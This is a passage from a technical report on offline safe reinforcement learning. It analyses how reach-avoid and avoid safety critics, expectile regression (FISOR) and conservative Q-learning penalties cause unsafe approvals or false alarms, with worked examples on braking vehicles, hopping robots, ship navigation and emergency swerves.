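The discount makes the backup a contraction, meaning it brings any two candidate critics closer together. If two critics disagree by at most 10 in every state, they disagree by at most 9.9 after one backup at γ = 0.99, and by at most 0.1 after 459 backups. Repeated backups therefore lead to the same solution from any starting point. Without the discount, the gap may never shrink.

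The vehicle shows what can go wrong. Suppose it has no accelerator and stands at (6, 0), where h = −6 and ℓ = 5. Its next state is always (6, 0) again, so the undiscounted reach-avoid rule becomes

V = max{ −6, min{ 5, V } }.

The correct value is 5, because the vehicle never reaches the goal. But every number from −6 to 5 satisfies the equation. If the network's initial value at (6, 0) is negative, the backup leaves it negative, and the critic classifies the state as safe even though the vehicle can't reach the goal from it. Recordings often contain such loops, for example when robots idle or cars queue.

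The undiscounted avoid rule has false solutions that cause the opposite mistake. At (6, 0), where the vehicle is parked, the rule becomes V = max{−6, V}, which holds for any V ≥ −6. A critic could therefore settle on V = 3 and wrongly classify the parked vehicle as unsafe.

With the discount, each equation has a single solution, 5 for reach-avoid and −6 for avoid, but convergence can be slow. Starting from −6, the reach-avoid value at (6, 0) becomes positive only after 79 backups, so a critic whose training stops early may still accept the loop.

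Fontanari and colleagues trained an undiscounted avoid critic on a simulated hopping robot, with failures as the only fixed targets, and it classified every test state as unsafe. By the study's own standard, a success rate of at least 99%, 23.6% of the test states were safe. The researchers explain that, without other fixed targets, training could pull the values only towards failure. Randomness may also have contributed, since a robot that faces a small risk at every step will eventually fall.

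### The discount errs in opposite directions

Blending in the current margin stabilises the value but also changes it. In the avoid problem, the current margin is never worse than the worst margin still to come, so the blend lowers the value and favours approval. The blend raises the value and favours refusal in the reach-avoid problem, because max{ℓ, h} is the result of stopping now, which is never better than the result of the best plan.

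With exact learning, we can calculate the size of both errors. If failure is certain in k steps and the labels are −1 and 25, the avoid value is

V = −1 + 26γᵏ.

At γ = 0.99, this value is 8.5 for a failure 100 steps away, 0.3 at 300 steps and slightly below 0 at 325. The critic therefore classifies a state as safe even when failure is certain, if that failure is at least 325 steps away. At ten decisions a second, 325 steps take about half a minute.

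For the reach-avoid problem, suppose both margins are −1 where their condition holds and 1 where it doesn't. If the system can safely reach the goal in k steps, then

V = 1 − 2γᵏ.

At γ = 0.99, this is positive for every k above 68, so the critic rejects states from which the goal is reachable but more than 68 steps away. The table gives the distance at which each error begins.

| Discount γ | Certain failure looks safe (M = 1) | Certain failure looks safe (M = 25) | Reachable goal looks unreachable (margins ±1) |
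|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 14 steps | 64 steps | 14 steps |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 325 steps | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 3,257 steps | 693 steps |

Before training, a designer can compare these distances with the longest delay between losing control of the outcome and the failure itself, and with the longest safe trip to the goal. If either is too long for the chosen γ, raising γ helps but slows learning. At 0.999, errors take about ten times as many backups to shrink by the same amount as at 0.99, and a small error made at every backup can build up to 1,000 times its size instead of 100.

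Changing the labels is a riskier way to extend the range. If safe states and the goal have margins of −25 while failures and states outside the goal stay at 1, the reach-avoid critic accepts goals up to 324 steps away. But the critic averages over outcomes, so an action that reaches the goal with probability 1 − p and fails with probability p gets a value of about p − 25(1 − p). The critic therefore accepts the action even if it fails 96% of the time.

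Margins of exactly 0 also cause problems. The vehicle's target margin, ℓ = max{d − 1, v}, reaches its minimum of 0 inside the goal region. With any discounting, every state outside the goal then has a value slightly above 0, so the critic classifies only the two parked goal states as safe and misclassifies the other 18 states from which the vehicle can succeed. Giving the goal a clearly negative margin, such as −1, fixes this.

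When outcomes are random, γᵏ is replaced by its average over possible runs, with runs that never fail counted as 0. The avoid value with two-valued labels is then −1 + (M + 1) times a discounted probability of failure, so a critic with a threshold of 0 approves only when this probability is at most 1/(M + 1). Zheng and colleagues prefer the avoid value to a total cost because the user doesn't have to choose a cost limit, but with these labels, choosing M sets a limit anyway. The limit is stricter for risks that recur. With M = 25 and γ = 0.99, the critic accepts a single immediate risk of almost 4%, but only about 0.04% per step if the risk recurs at every step.

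The discount isn't always the main source of error. Wang and Zhang tested FISOR on a simulated car steering around a circular obstacle, a problem small enough to check against a grid solution. FISOR classified none of the unsafe states as safe, but it classified 5.52% of the safe states as unsafe. Wang and Zhang point out that its zero threshold doesn't exactly match the true boundary, but the discount alone would shift the boundary so that more states counted as safe. It would also hardly shift it here, because a car that can't avoid this obstacle hits it within about ten steps. A more likely cause is that the critic averages over recorded actions, many of which were random steering.

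### Backups that keep the sign exact

Another way to discount is to shrink the margins themselves, multiplying a margin met t steps ahead by γᵗ. Because γᵗ is positive, this never changes a margin's sign, so the zero boundary does not move. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) proves that a backup of this kind is a contraction for the problem of reaching a target, and that its only solution is negative exactly where the system can reach the target. The proofs cover continuous-time systems, and the paper treats the avoid problem as analogous. In its numerical tests, the learned boundaries closely matched those of standard Hamilton–Jacobi solutions.

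Li and colleagues have a version for reach-avoid problems in discrete steps. In this report's sign convention, it is

V(s) = max{ h(s), min{ ℓ(s), γ min over a of V(s′) } }.

They prove that it identifies the correct set of states for every γ below 1, whereas the blended rule does so only as γ approaches 1. If the system can safely reach a goal with margin −1 in k steps, the value is −γᵏ, which is always negative but approaches zero as k grows. At 300 steps and γ = 0.99, it is about −0.05.

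Under this rule, approval has to mean V < 0. For the vehicle without an accelerator at (6, 0), the equation becomes V = max{−6, min{5, 0.99V}}, whose only solution is 0, so approving values at or below 0 would accept the loop. The margins must also be strictly negative along the whole path, so a vehicle that touches the wall at h = 0 no longer counts as safe.

The rule is less useful for avoidance alone. Li and colleagues show that without a goal, every viable state has a value of exactly 0 and every other state has a value above 0. As with a cost limit of zero, the user then has to add a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05 and a failure margin of 1, the critic would classify a state as safe even if failure is certain, as long as it is 299 or more steps away.

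Li and colleagues also prove that their value function is continuous if γ times the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states is below 1. Continuity should make the function easier for a network to learn. If an unstable system can stretch distances by 2% a step, γ has to be below about 0.98, which shrinks distant values even faster.

Wang and Zhang's test with the car included a method with a sign-preserving backup, which they call FVI. It classified 0.21% of the unsafe states as safe and 0.91% of the safe states as unsafe, far fewer false alarms than FISOR. It took 2,985 seconds to train, compared with 84 for FISOR. FVI used the car's equations of motion, while FISOR had only recorded transitions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the backup. Wang and Zhang warn that the shrinking values leave little room for network error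 over long horizons. They avoid the problem by learning whether a state belongs to a safe set, one step at a time.

### Learning the probability of success

If outcomes are random, a designer can train the critic to estimate a probability. Fontanari and colleagues define V(s) as the probability that the system reaches the goal before it fails. The training target is 0 in a failed state, 1 in a goal state and the next state's value everywhere else. Averages of these targets are still probabilities, so the user can set the risk limit directly, for example by approving states with V of at least 0.99, rather than indirectly through M.

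Fontanari and colleagues compared their critic with one that assumes the worst disturbance within known bounds. In a one-dimensional example, where the disturbance could be up to four times as strong as the control, the worst-case critic approved only states already in the target, while theirs approved a much larger region. They also tested both critics on a drone race with a 12-dimensional state and on the hopping robot, estimating the true success rate of about 1,000 states by simulating 4,000 runs from each. In the drone race, their critic at its standard threshold approved fewer unsafe states and rejected fewer safe ones. On the robot, the worst-case critic's median rate of unsafe approvals was about 4 percentage points higher than theirs. A correct worst-case critic should hardly ever approve unsafe states, and they suggest that its learned opponent had failed to find the worst disturbances.

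The learned probabilities were less reliable once the critic influenced the robot's behaviour. In another test, the hopping robot switched to a backup policy whenever its predicted chance of success fell below 99%. At the noise level used in training, it completed 97.2% of its runs with the switch and 90.8% without it. With stronger noise, the figures were 91.0% and 83.1%. Fontanari and colleagues attribute the shortfall from 99% to a mismatch between the states in the training data and those the robot visited in use.

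The training data came from running one chosen policy in a simulator from random starting states. The targets need only pairs of successive states and a way to recognise failure and the goal, so the learning rule also works on recorded transitions. With recordings, though, the critic learns how often the recorded behaviour succeeded. If 1% of drivers brake at state (1, 2) and the rest crash, the critic gives that state a value of about 0.01, even though braking always works. The method therefore suits a designer with logs of the backup controller that will take over in an emergency. It is less suited to finding every viable state from mixed recordings of human driving.

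A fixed dataset also makes loops harder to rule out. Fontanari and colleagues assume that every run eventually reaches either the goal or a failure, because otherwise their undiscounted rule can also have several solutions. If a vehicle stays parked away from the goal, the learning target is the critic's own current value, so any probability satisfies the rule. Discounting would remove the false solutions, but a goal k steps away would then have a value of at most γᵏ. With γ = 0.99 and a threshold of 0.99, the critic would reject every goal more than one step away. Accepting goals 100 steps away would require a γ of about 0.9999.

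### Allowing a limited amount of cost

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) adds the remaining cost budget to the state to adapt reachability to tasks that can tolerate a few violations. The method learns Q_C(s, a), the lowest expected discounted cost that can follow an action, and permits the action if Q_C(s, a) is no more than the remaining budget δ. It learns this cost critic separately from the reward, so the two objectives don't compete during the critic's training.

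In a deterministic system, the budget falls by each cost c as it occurs, and the rule δ′ = (δ − c)/γ adjusts it for discounting. In a random system, an unlucky outcome could leave the system in a state where even the cheapest course of action exceeds the budget. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore use

δ′ = V_C(s′) + (δ − Q_C(s, a))/γ,

where V_C(s′) is the lowest expected cost from the next state. The new budget is what that state requires plus whatever was left over.

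For example, suppose there is no discounting and an action has no immediate cost. It has a 10% chance of leading to a state where the lowest expected cost is 5, and otherwise leads to a state where the lowest expected cost is 0. The action's expected cost is therefore 0.5, so a budget of 1 permits it with 0.5 left over. This remainder is added to the next state's lowest expected cost, so the new budget is 5.5 after the bad outcome and 0.5 after the good one. The average is still 1, which is why Brahmanage and Kumar can prove that the expected cost stays within the original limit. The cost of a single run can still be several times that limit. The proof also assumes that the cost critic is correct, and a critic that underestimates costs would permit actions whose expected cost exceeds the budget.

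The method works with a fixed dataset because the designer can attach many budgets to the same recorded transition. During training, Brahmanage and Kumar pair each transition with random budgets large enough to permit the recorded action, so they don't discard any data. One trained policy can operate under different limits. The method's average normalized cost was at or below the limit of 1 on all 38 DSRL tasks, and it earned the highest reward among the safe policies on 16. Some averages were close to the limit. On one driving task, the mean was 0.94 with a standard deviation of 0.17 across random seeds and cost limits, so some individual results probably exceeded 1.

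Brahmanage and Kumar also trained a ship-navigation policy on about two years of vessel tracks from the Singapore Strait. The policy received a reward for reaching its destination and a cost of 1 for coming within 555 metres of another vessel. They tested it in a simulator on the most congested 20% of scenarios, with the surrounding ships repeating their recorded movements. The policy reached its destination in 88% of runs and had a close-encounter rate of 26%, compared with 30% for the human captains. Three other learned policies had lower close-encounter rates, between 11% and 23%, but reached their destinations in between 0% and 73% of runs.

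The reduction from 30% to 26% is only slightly larger than the standard deviation of 3 percentage points across the three training runs. The simulated ships also couldn't react to the policy, whereas a real captain might give way or turn into its path.

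## Learning from recorded actions only

The backups in the previous section take a minimum over all actions available in the next state, including actions absent from the dataset. FISOR and several later critics therefore replace the minimum with a calculation that uses only recorded actions. This prevents many unsafe approvals but also causes false alarms, and the designer's settings largely determine how many.

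### Why the minimum picks out errors

Suppose that a state is hopeless, so every action there has a true value of 1. The network estimates values for ten actions that are not in the dataset, and its errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each action has about a 16% chance of getting a value at or below 0, and the chance that at least one of them does is 82%. Taking the minimum over actions selects such a value, so the hopeless state is usually classified as safe even though the network's estimates are right on average. Real errors are similar for similar actions, which lowers this probability, but a continuous action such as a steering angle has far more than ten possible values, which raises it.

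As in the braking example, the backup then passes the low value to earlier states. Zheng et al. and Keswani et al. both avoid the full minimum because it underestimates danger.

The same error is easier to notice when a learner maximises reward, because the estimates often grow without limit while performance collapses, as Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. An avoid backup takes the maximum with the current failure margin, so with labels of −1 and 25, no training target can fall below −1. In the worst case, the critic gives −1 to every state where the system has not yet failed and predicts nothing beyond the labels, but its training curves can still look stable. A more useful warning sign is that the critic's values rise above 0 only in states where the system has already failed.

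### FISOR's two regressions

FISOR learns two functions, Q(s, a) for a state and an action and V(s) for a state alone. Each training step has three parts:

1. Draw 256 recorded transitions at random.
2. Move V(s) towards the lower values of Q(s, a) among the recorded actions.
3. Move Q(s, a) towards the discounted avoid backup, with V(s′) in place of the minimum over actions, using ordinary squared error.

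The second part replaces the minimum. Its loss for each recorded pair is

w · (Q(s, a) − V(s))², where w = τ if Q(s, a) is below V(s), and w = 1 − τ if it is above.

With τ = 0.5, both weights are equal and V becomes the ordinary average of the recorded actions' values. With τ = 0.9, an action whose value is below V, and therefore safer, counts nine times as much as one whose value is above V, which pulls V down towards the values of the safest recorded actions. This asymmetric average is called an expectile. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, devised this method for rewards, where the expectile leans towards the highest values. They prove that as τ approaches 1, the expectile approaches the highest value among the actions that the behaviour policy can take. Zheng and colleagues reversed the weights because lower values are better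 in an avoid problem.

Neither regression uses the value of an unseen action. The V regression evaluates Q only at recorded state-action pairs, and the Q target contains V(s′), which takes no action as input. FISOR also needs no separate model of the behaviour policy to determine which actions the data support. However, the method does not exclude unseen states from training, so V(s′) can still be an extrapolation.

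Zheng and colleagues used τ = 0.9, γ = 0.99 and M = 25 on all 26 of their benchmark tasks. Each network had two hidden layers of 256 units. They trained two copies of Q and used the larger of the two values, which makes the estimate more cautious. If the copies have independent, normally distributed errors of equal size, taking the larger value raises the average estimate by 0.56 standard deviations. A million training steps, including those for the policy, took about 45 minutes on one graphics card. Keswani and colleagues kept the same critic in their 2026 successor and changed mainly the policy.

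### How many recorded actions have to be safe

The data-supported viable set requires only one recorded safe action in each state. An expectile requires more. Suppose that a share p of the recorded actions in a state is safe, with Q = −1, and the rest lead to failure, with Q = M. The loss is smallest where the pull of the safe actions equals the pull of the others:

τp(V + 1) = (1 − τ)(1 − p)(M − V).

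The critic approves the state if V is at or below 0. Setting V = 0 and solving for p gives the smallest share that is enough:

p = M(1 − τ) / (M(1 − τ) + τ).

| τ | Required safe share, M = 1 | Required safe share, M = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 86% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 74% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 20% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 2.4% |

With FISOR's settings, about 74% of the recorded actions in a state have to be safe for the critic to label the state safe. Each safe action counts nine times as much as a failing one, but the failing one lies 25 units above the threshold and the safe one only 1 unit below it. If half of the drivers brake in time and half crash, V is 1.6 and the critic labels the state unsafe, although the data contain plenty of proof that braking works.

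The requirement gets stricter when the system needs several correct actions in a row. A vehicle at (1, 2) has to brake there and again at (0, 1). Suppose 80% of drivers brake in each state and the rest hit the wall. The critic gives (0, 1) a value of about −0.3 and approves it. Braking at (1, 2) then leads to a value of −0.3 instead of −1, which raises the value of (1, 2) to about 0.4, and the critic rejects it. If 90% of drivers act correctly in each state, the critic approves states that need up to three correct actions in a row and rejects those that need four. The discount barely changes these figures.

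These false alarms occur where a safety critic is most useful, in states where most people make a mistake and a few recover. The same requirement may explain why FISOR rejected some safe states in the simulated car test.

Support is therefore a matter of degree for this kind of critic, and τ and M together set the rate of false alarms. Lowering M reduces the required share, but it also makes the critic accept riskier actions when outcomes are random. A designer can instead choose M from the acceptable risk, estimate how often the dataset shows the saving action in difficult states, and solve for τ:

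τ = M(1 − p) / (M(1 − p) + p).

If one driver in ten brakes and M = 25, τ has to be at least 0.9956.

Values of τ this close to 1 bring back part of the original problem. At τ = 0.999, one recorded action with a value that is too low can outweigh hundreds of others with correct values. Training can correct such errors because they are now limited to recorded actions, but a network never fits all of its data exactly. In tests with rewards, *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that a high τ reduced the total score of Kostrikov and colleagues' implicit Q-learning by 16.2%. That study did not measure safety, but its result is a reason to check the effect of raising τ.

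When states are continuous, p is the share of safe actions across a neighbourhood of similar states, because the dataset contains most states only once, with a single action. If V could fit each of those states separately, it would equal Q(s, a) for the recorded action, whatever the value of τ. The expectile can compare actions only because the network treats neighbouring states as similar. Nobody chooses the size of the neighbourhood directly, and a larger or longer-trained network can shrink it and change which states the critic classifies as safe, even if τ and M stay the same.

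An engineer can look for these false alarms without running the system. Keswani and colleagues exclude transitions with V(s) > 0 and Q(s, a) ≤ 0 from policy training because they contradict the rule that V is the minimum of Q. But an expectile also produces this pattern when the failing actions outweigh a safe one. Counting these transitions shows how often the critic labels a state unsafe despite rating a recorded action there as safe. A few may instead come from Q values that are too low, so it makes sense to compare them with what happened later in the recordings. Excluding these transitions also means that the policy doesn't learn from some of the recoveries in the data.

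### Lucky outcomes

An expectile should compare only actions, but taking it over the one-step training targets can make it compare outcomes as well. Each target depends on the next state, so in a random system a good target may come from a lucky transition instead of a good action. Kostrikov and colleagues warn about this problem in a simpler version of their method.

Suppose that every driver brakes at (1, 2), but 20% of the time the brakes slip and the car hits the wall. With M = 25, the average target for the only action is 0.2 × 25 − 0.8 = 4.2, so the critic should reject the state. An expectile over the outcomes with τ = 0.9 counts each safe stop nine times as much as each crash. This lowers the value to about −0.3, so the critic accepts the state despite the 20% chance of a crash. The value is the same as when 80% of drivers chose to brake and the brakes always worked.

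The formula for p now gives the required probability of a safe outcome instead of the required share of safe actions. At τ = 0.9 and M = 25, the critic accepts a failure probability of up to 26%, compared with 3.8% for an ordinary average. At τ = 0.99 it accepts up to 80%. Raising τ reduces false alarms when it applies to actions, but here it applies to outcomes and leads to unsafe approvals.

Separating Q from V solves this problem in principle. Q is trained with ordinary squared error, so it averages over the possible next states, and V then takes the expectile over actions only. FISOR has this structure. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025) instead train a single function on one-step targets in *V-OCBF*, which learns a control barrier function from recordings. They use an expectile rather than a maximum because it is less sensitive to misleadingly good next states caused by disturbances,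 but the bias remains whenever outcomes are random. In a deterministic system with complete measurements, neither design has this bias.

Even the separate Q function needs several examples of similar actions to average their outcomes. If a dataset contains a single risky overtaking manoeuvre and it happens to succeed, Q learns to rate the manoeuvre as safe, and the expectile then gives it more weight. A Q network that memorises individual transitions has the same problem even when the dataset is large.

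### Testing FISOR's critic

Zheng and colleagues compared FISOR's avoid value with the expected total cost as ways to identify the states from which safety is possible. The expected total cost should be exactly 0 for these states. They tested both on eight tasks in which a simulated ball, car, drone or four-legged robot has to run or circle without breaking a safety limit.

| Task | Reward, total cost | Reward, avoid value | Normalized cost, total cost | Normalized cost, avoid value |
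|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntRun | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| BallRun | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| CarRun | −0.33 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| DroneRun | −0.11 | 0.30 | **5.12** | 0.55 |
| AntCircle | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BallCircle | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| CarCircle | 0.01 | 0.40 | **2.16** | 0.11 |
| DroneCircle | −0.21 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

The avoid value led to a higher reward on every task, averaging 0.39 compared with −0.03. Zheng and colleagues explain that small errors in the total-cost critic made far too many states look unsafe, so the policy gave up reward to escape dangers that didn't exist. False alarms alone don't explain the two results in bold, where the total-cost version also exceeded the cost limit. Its values may also have ranked actions badly, but the experiment measured only the finished policy, so it can't separate errors in ranking actions from errors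 in classifying states.

A smaller experiment compared the region that each critic classified as safe with the correct one. A simulated vehicle, described by its position, speed and heading, had to steer around two circular hazards. Half of the 100,000 transitions came from a trained controller and half from a randomly initialized policy. Zheng and colleagues computed the correct region by assuming that the vehicle brakes as hard as possible and turns away from the hazards. FISOR's region was close to the correct one, while the total-cost critic's, with a tolerance of 0.001, was much less accurate.

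They also varied τ in this experiment, and lower values shrank the approved region, as the formula for the required share predicts. Zheng and colleagues consider the smaller region acceptable because it is unlikely to include unsafe states. On CarPush1, a task in which a simulated car pushes an object past hazards, a higher τ made the policy less conservative but had little effect on whether it met the cost limit. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one task and is based on average cost, which can stay below the limit even if a few unsafe approvals lead to crashes.

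In another test, they trained FISOR on half and then a tenth of the data. It became slightly less safe but still met the cost limits, while the competing methods failed with a tenth of the data. But removing transitions at random would mostly thin out the coverage, so this test doesn't show how FISOR performs when the saving action is missing.

FISOR did not eliminate violations on every task. Zheng and colleagues give two possible reasons. The critic and its constraints apply only to states in the dataset, so they offer little protection if the policy reaches other states. Limited data also make it hard to learn correct values even for states in the dataset. Zheng and colleagues add that disturbances could distort the critic's estimates.

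### A critic for emergency swerves

Jiang and colleagues used the same pair of regressions to learn when a real car can still swerve around an obstacle without spinning. Five professional drivers made more than 300 avoidance runs in an ordinary production car, with different starting speeds, starting distances and control limits. The critic's six state variables are the car's forward speed, sideways speed and yaw rate (how fast it is turning), and the obstacle's relative heading and relative position in two directions. The actions are steering and drive or brake torque.

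Mirroring the recordings and shifting positions at random increased the dataset to about 4.4 million transitions. About 65% of the trajectories avoided a collision, so the data contain many examples on both sides of the boundary. Shifting the obstacle relative to a recorded manoeuvre is an easy way to create new near misses and collisions, because the car's motion doesn't depend on where the obstacle is. This works as long as the failure margin is recalculated after the shift and the driver's actions are treated as possible choices, not natural reactions to the new position.

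The critic uses τ = 0.8, lower than FISOR's 0.9, but its labels are graded margins. The required share then depends on how far the values lie from 0. If safe manoeuvres have the value −m and failing ones have the value n, at least

n(1 − τ) / (n(1 − τ) + mτ)

of the recorded manoeuvres have to be safe. When m and n are equal, 20% is enough. When the safe manoeuvres clear the limit by only a tenth as much as the others exceed it, the required share rises to 71%. A narrow escape therefore has little influence on the critic, even though it is the best evidence of where the boundary lies.

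Jiang and colleagues give more weight to states near the boundary during training, weighting each sample by 1/(|V(s)| + ε), where ε is a small constant. If ε is 0.01, a state with a current value of 0 counts about 100 times as much as one with a value of 1 or −1. Training therefore concentrates on states where a small error can change the verdict. However, the weight depends on the critic's own estimate, so a hopeless state that the critic wrongly rates at −1 gets almost no extra weight. The method therefore helps least with the most serious unsafe approvals.

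The training target also differs from their definition of safety, which requires the car to stay safe under the worst disturbance, such as an unexpected change in grip. The target uses only the next state in the recording, and squared error averages over the disturbances that happened to occur. The trained critic therefore estimates safety under typical disturbances on the test surface, not the worst ones.

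The learned boundary changes in sensible ways. On a slippery surface with a friction coefficient of 0.3, the region from which the critic predicts failure extends further in front of the obstacle as speed rises from 10 to 15 metres per second. The region becomes lopsided when the car is already turned to one side. Jiang and colleagues don't compare the boundary with an independent solution, so the rate of either error can't be estimated from these pictures.

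They then used the critic to train a steering policy in simulation, penalising it whenever V rose above 0. They compared it with a version that used only the current margin h, and ran each with ten random seeds. Every run avoided the obstacle. All the runs with the critic also reached the target 80 metres down the road without leaving the road or turning too far, compared with 70% of those without it, a difference of three runs if each seed stands for one run. A third version kept the critic but used a simpler rule for adjusting the weight of the safety penalty, and reached the target in 90% of runs.

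Finally, they tested the policy in a car on a real slippery surface at about 15 metres per second, with stability control switched off, and compared it with a conventional planner and controller.

| Measurement in the real car | Policy trained with the critic | Conventional controller |
|---|---|---|
| Highest critic value V | −0.031 | −0.022 |
| Highest collision margin | −1.148 | −1.039 |
| Highest stability margin | −3.966 | −2.563 |
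| Peak sideways speed | 0.67 m/s | 1.24 m/s |
| Peak yaw rate | 15.5°/s | 32.1°/s |
| Peak steering angle | 4.96° | 11.25° |

The critic value is weak evidence because the policy was trained to keep it low. The new policy also did better on all the other measurements, which don't depend on the critic. However, these come from one comparison with a stationary obstacle, and a successful swerve shows only that the critic was useful during training. To measure the critic's errors, the researchers would have to test both states it accepted and states it rejected.

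### Inventing the missing transitions

A learner can also handle unseen actions by predicting their outcomes. It first fits a model of the system to the recorded transitions. It then starts from recorded states, tries new actions in the model and adds the predicted transitions to its training data. In the braking example, the model might predict that braking at (1, 2) works even if nobody ever tried it.

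A fitted model can be wrong where data are scarce. Tayal and colleagues tested this on a simulated ground vehicle that has to avoid an obstacle. When they learned the barrier function directly from recordings, 98.28% of episodes were safe, compared with 94.64% when they learned it through a fitted model. Both versions used a fitted model to choose actions afterwards, so the difference came from training.

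A more accurate model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Sims and colleagues took MOBILE, a leading method for learning rewards inside a model, and replaced its learned model with the true dynamics. On a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, its score on one hopping-robot dataset fell from 112.6 to 6.1, and its scores on all three walking-robot datasets fell below 8. It lost little on two of the three running-robot datasets, so the failure depends on the task.

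The cause is that the simulated runs are short. Prediction errors build up over time, so these methods usually simulate only a few steps from each recorded state. Some states, which Sims and colleagues call edge-of-reach states, can be reached only on the last step. They appear in the training data only as next states, never as starting states, so the learner uses their values as targets without training those values. The optimisation then selects the states whose errors make their values most favourable.

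The same thing can happen to an avoid critic with a perfect model. Suppose the learner simulates one step from (2, 2), two metres from the wall at speed 2, and the dataset has no transition that starts at (0, 2). If the vehicle holds its speed, the simulation ends at (0, 2), where the vehicle hasn't failed yet but can no longer stop. If the network happens to give (0, 2) a value of −1, the backup treats holding speed at (2, 2) as safe. A second simulated step would have taken the vehicle into the wall and supplied the missing label.

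Sims and colleagues confirmed the cause in a simple task where a point moves across a plane. The learner had the true dynamics but trained on runs of only 10 steps instead of the full 30. Its value estimates kept growing, and its final policy moved the point toward an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of the reward. Supplying the correct values at edge-of-reach states alone fixed the problem, although they made up only 0.4% of the states the learner used.

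MOBILE and similar methods normally subtract a penalty in states where their learned model is uncertain. These states tend to be far from the recordings, as edge-of-reach states are, so the penalty accidentally hid the edge-of-reach problem. With the true dynamics, the uncertainty is zero and the penalty disappears. Improving the model without changing anything else could therefore make the critic worse.

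RAVL, the remedy Sims and colleagues propose, trains several value networks and uses the lowest of their values for each target. The networks give similar values where they have training data and tend to disagree at edge-of-reach states, so those states get lower values. With the true dynamics, RAVL scored between 76 and 109 on all nine datasets. For an avoid critic, the equivalent pessimistic choice is the highest value among several networks. This helps only if the networks disagree where data are missing. If they all mistake an unsafe state for a safe one, the critic still rates it as safe.

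## Adding a penalty for unfamiliar states and actions

Training only on recorded actions keeps unreliable estimates for other actions out of the backup, but the finished critic still produces them. A safety filter must rate any action a controller proposes, including unrecorded ones, and FISOR's training does not constrain Q's values for those. Penalty methods train these values too, by raising the predicted hazard where data are sparse. This prevents some unsafe approvals but causes more false alarms, and in some designs it also lowers the predicted hazard of common dangerous actions.

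### Conservative Q-learning with the sign reversed

Most of these methods are based on conservative Q-learning, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. It was designed for learning from rewards, where the harmful mistake is overestimating a value. In each recorded state, the method lowers the values of sampled actions and raises those of recorded actions. An unseen action then gets a high value only if the evidence for it outweighs the penalty.

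For a hazard critic the harmful mistake is a value that is too low, so the signs flip. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) made this change in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, for a critic that predicts the probability of failure. In words, the critic minimises

α × (average Q over recorded actions − average Q over sampled actions) + ½ × (average squared error against the backup).

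The bracketed term raises the critic's values for sampled actions and lowers them for recorded ones, and α sets how strongly it does so. Bharadhwaj and colleagues used the critic while a robot was still exploring, redrawing each proposed action up to 100 times until one passed the critic's check. On five simulated tasks, this cut the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. However, their learner kept collecting data, so it could correct some of its mistakes.

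### Rare safe actions and common unsafe ones

The size of the push depends on how often the data contain an action. Let β be the share of recordings in a state that take the action, μ the share of the penalty's samples that do, and T the ordinary backup target. If the critic is a table with one entry per state and action, that entry contributes

α(β − μ)Q + ½β(Q − T)²

to the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

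Q = T + α(μ − β)/β.

The penalty therefore raises the critic's value for actions that are rarer in the data than in the samples, and lowers it for actions that are more common. For example, with two possible actions and μ = 0.5 for each, the value rises by 4α for an action that makes up 10% of the data and falls by 0.44α for one that makes up 90%.

Suppose the braking vehicle is at (1, 2), where 10% of drivers brake and the rest hold their speed and hit the wall. If we ignore the discount and use labels of −1 for safe and 1 for failed, the correct values are −1 for braking and 1 for holding.

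| α | Braking (safe) | Holding speed (crash) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 | both correct |
| 0.1 | −0.60 | 0.96 | both correct |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.78 | both refused, and the crash looks less dangerous |
| 2.5 | 9.00 | −0.11 | braking refused, **crash approved** |

A larger failure label raises the α at which the critic accepts the crash. With M = 25, this happens only when α exceeds 56. However, the critic ranks the crash as the better action once α exceeds 5.9, and it still rejects braking at any α above 0.25.

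Kumar and colleagues point out the same effect for rewards. Their guarantee covers the average value over the actions the policy takes, so the values of single actions can still err in the harmful direction. Bharadhwaj and colleagues describe their reversed critic as an upper bound on the probability of failure, but their loss also lowers the critic's estimates for recorded actions, so the theorem supports this bound only for the average over the policy's actions. A safety filter checks one action at a time and therefore can't rely on the theorem.

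Sampling from the current policy, as Bharadhwaj and colleagues do, can make the problem worse. If the policy has learned to brake 90% of the time at (1, 2), the value of braking rises by 8α and the value of holding falls by 0.89α. The penalty is largest where the policy has improved most on the drivers. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the policy's average penalty as a chi-squared distance between the policy and the data, and reports that conservative Q-learning scored lower on two simulated robots as random actions made up more of the dataset. That experiment measured reward, but adding random actions makes the expert's actions rarer, and this penalty hurts the expert's actions when they are rare.

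A simpler version, also from Kumar and colleagues, leaves out the push on recorded actions. For a hazard critic, the shift becomes αμ/β, which is never negative, so no action is rated safer than its backup value. At (1, 2), the value rises by 5α for braking and by 0.56α for holding. This version suits a filter better if unsafe approvals are the main worry, though it causes more false alarms. Kumar and colleagues also show that the α needed to outweigh sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of recordings, so a larger dataset needs a weaker penalty.

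Neither formula applies to an action with no recordings. For such an action, β is 0, so no squared error counteracts the penalty, and the action's value in a table rises without limit. In the earlier example with no recordings of late braking, a strong penalty would make the critic correctly reject (0, 2), but also reject the three viable states (1, 2), (2, 2) and (3, 2).

### How small penalties build up

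Each backup passes the penalty from later states to earlier ones. Suppose that the penalty raises the value by δ at every step, and that the vehicle is parked where h = −1. The discounted avoid backup becomes

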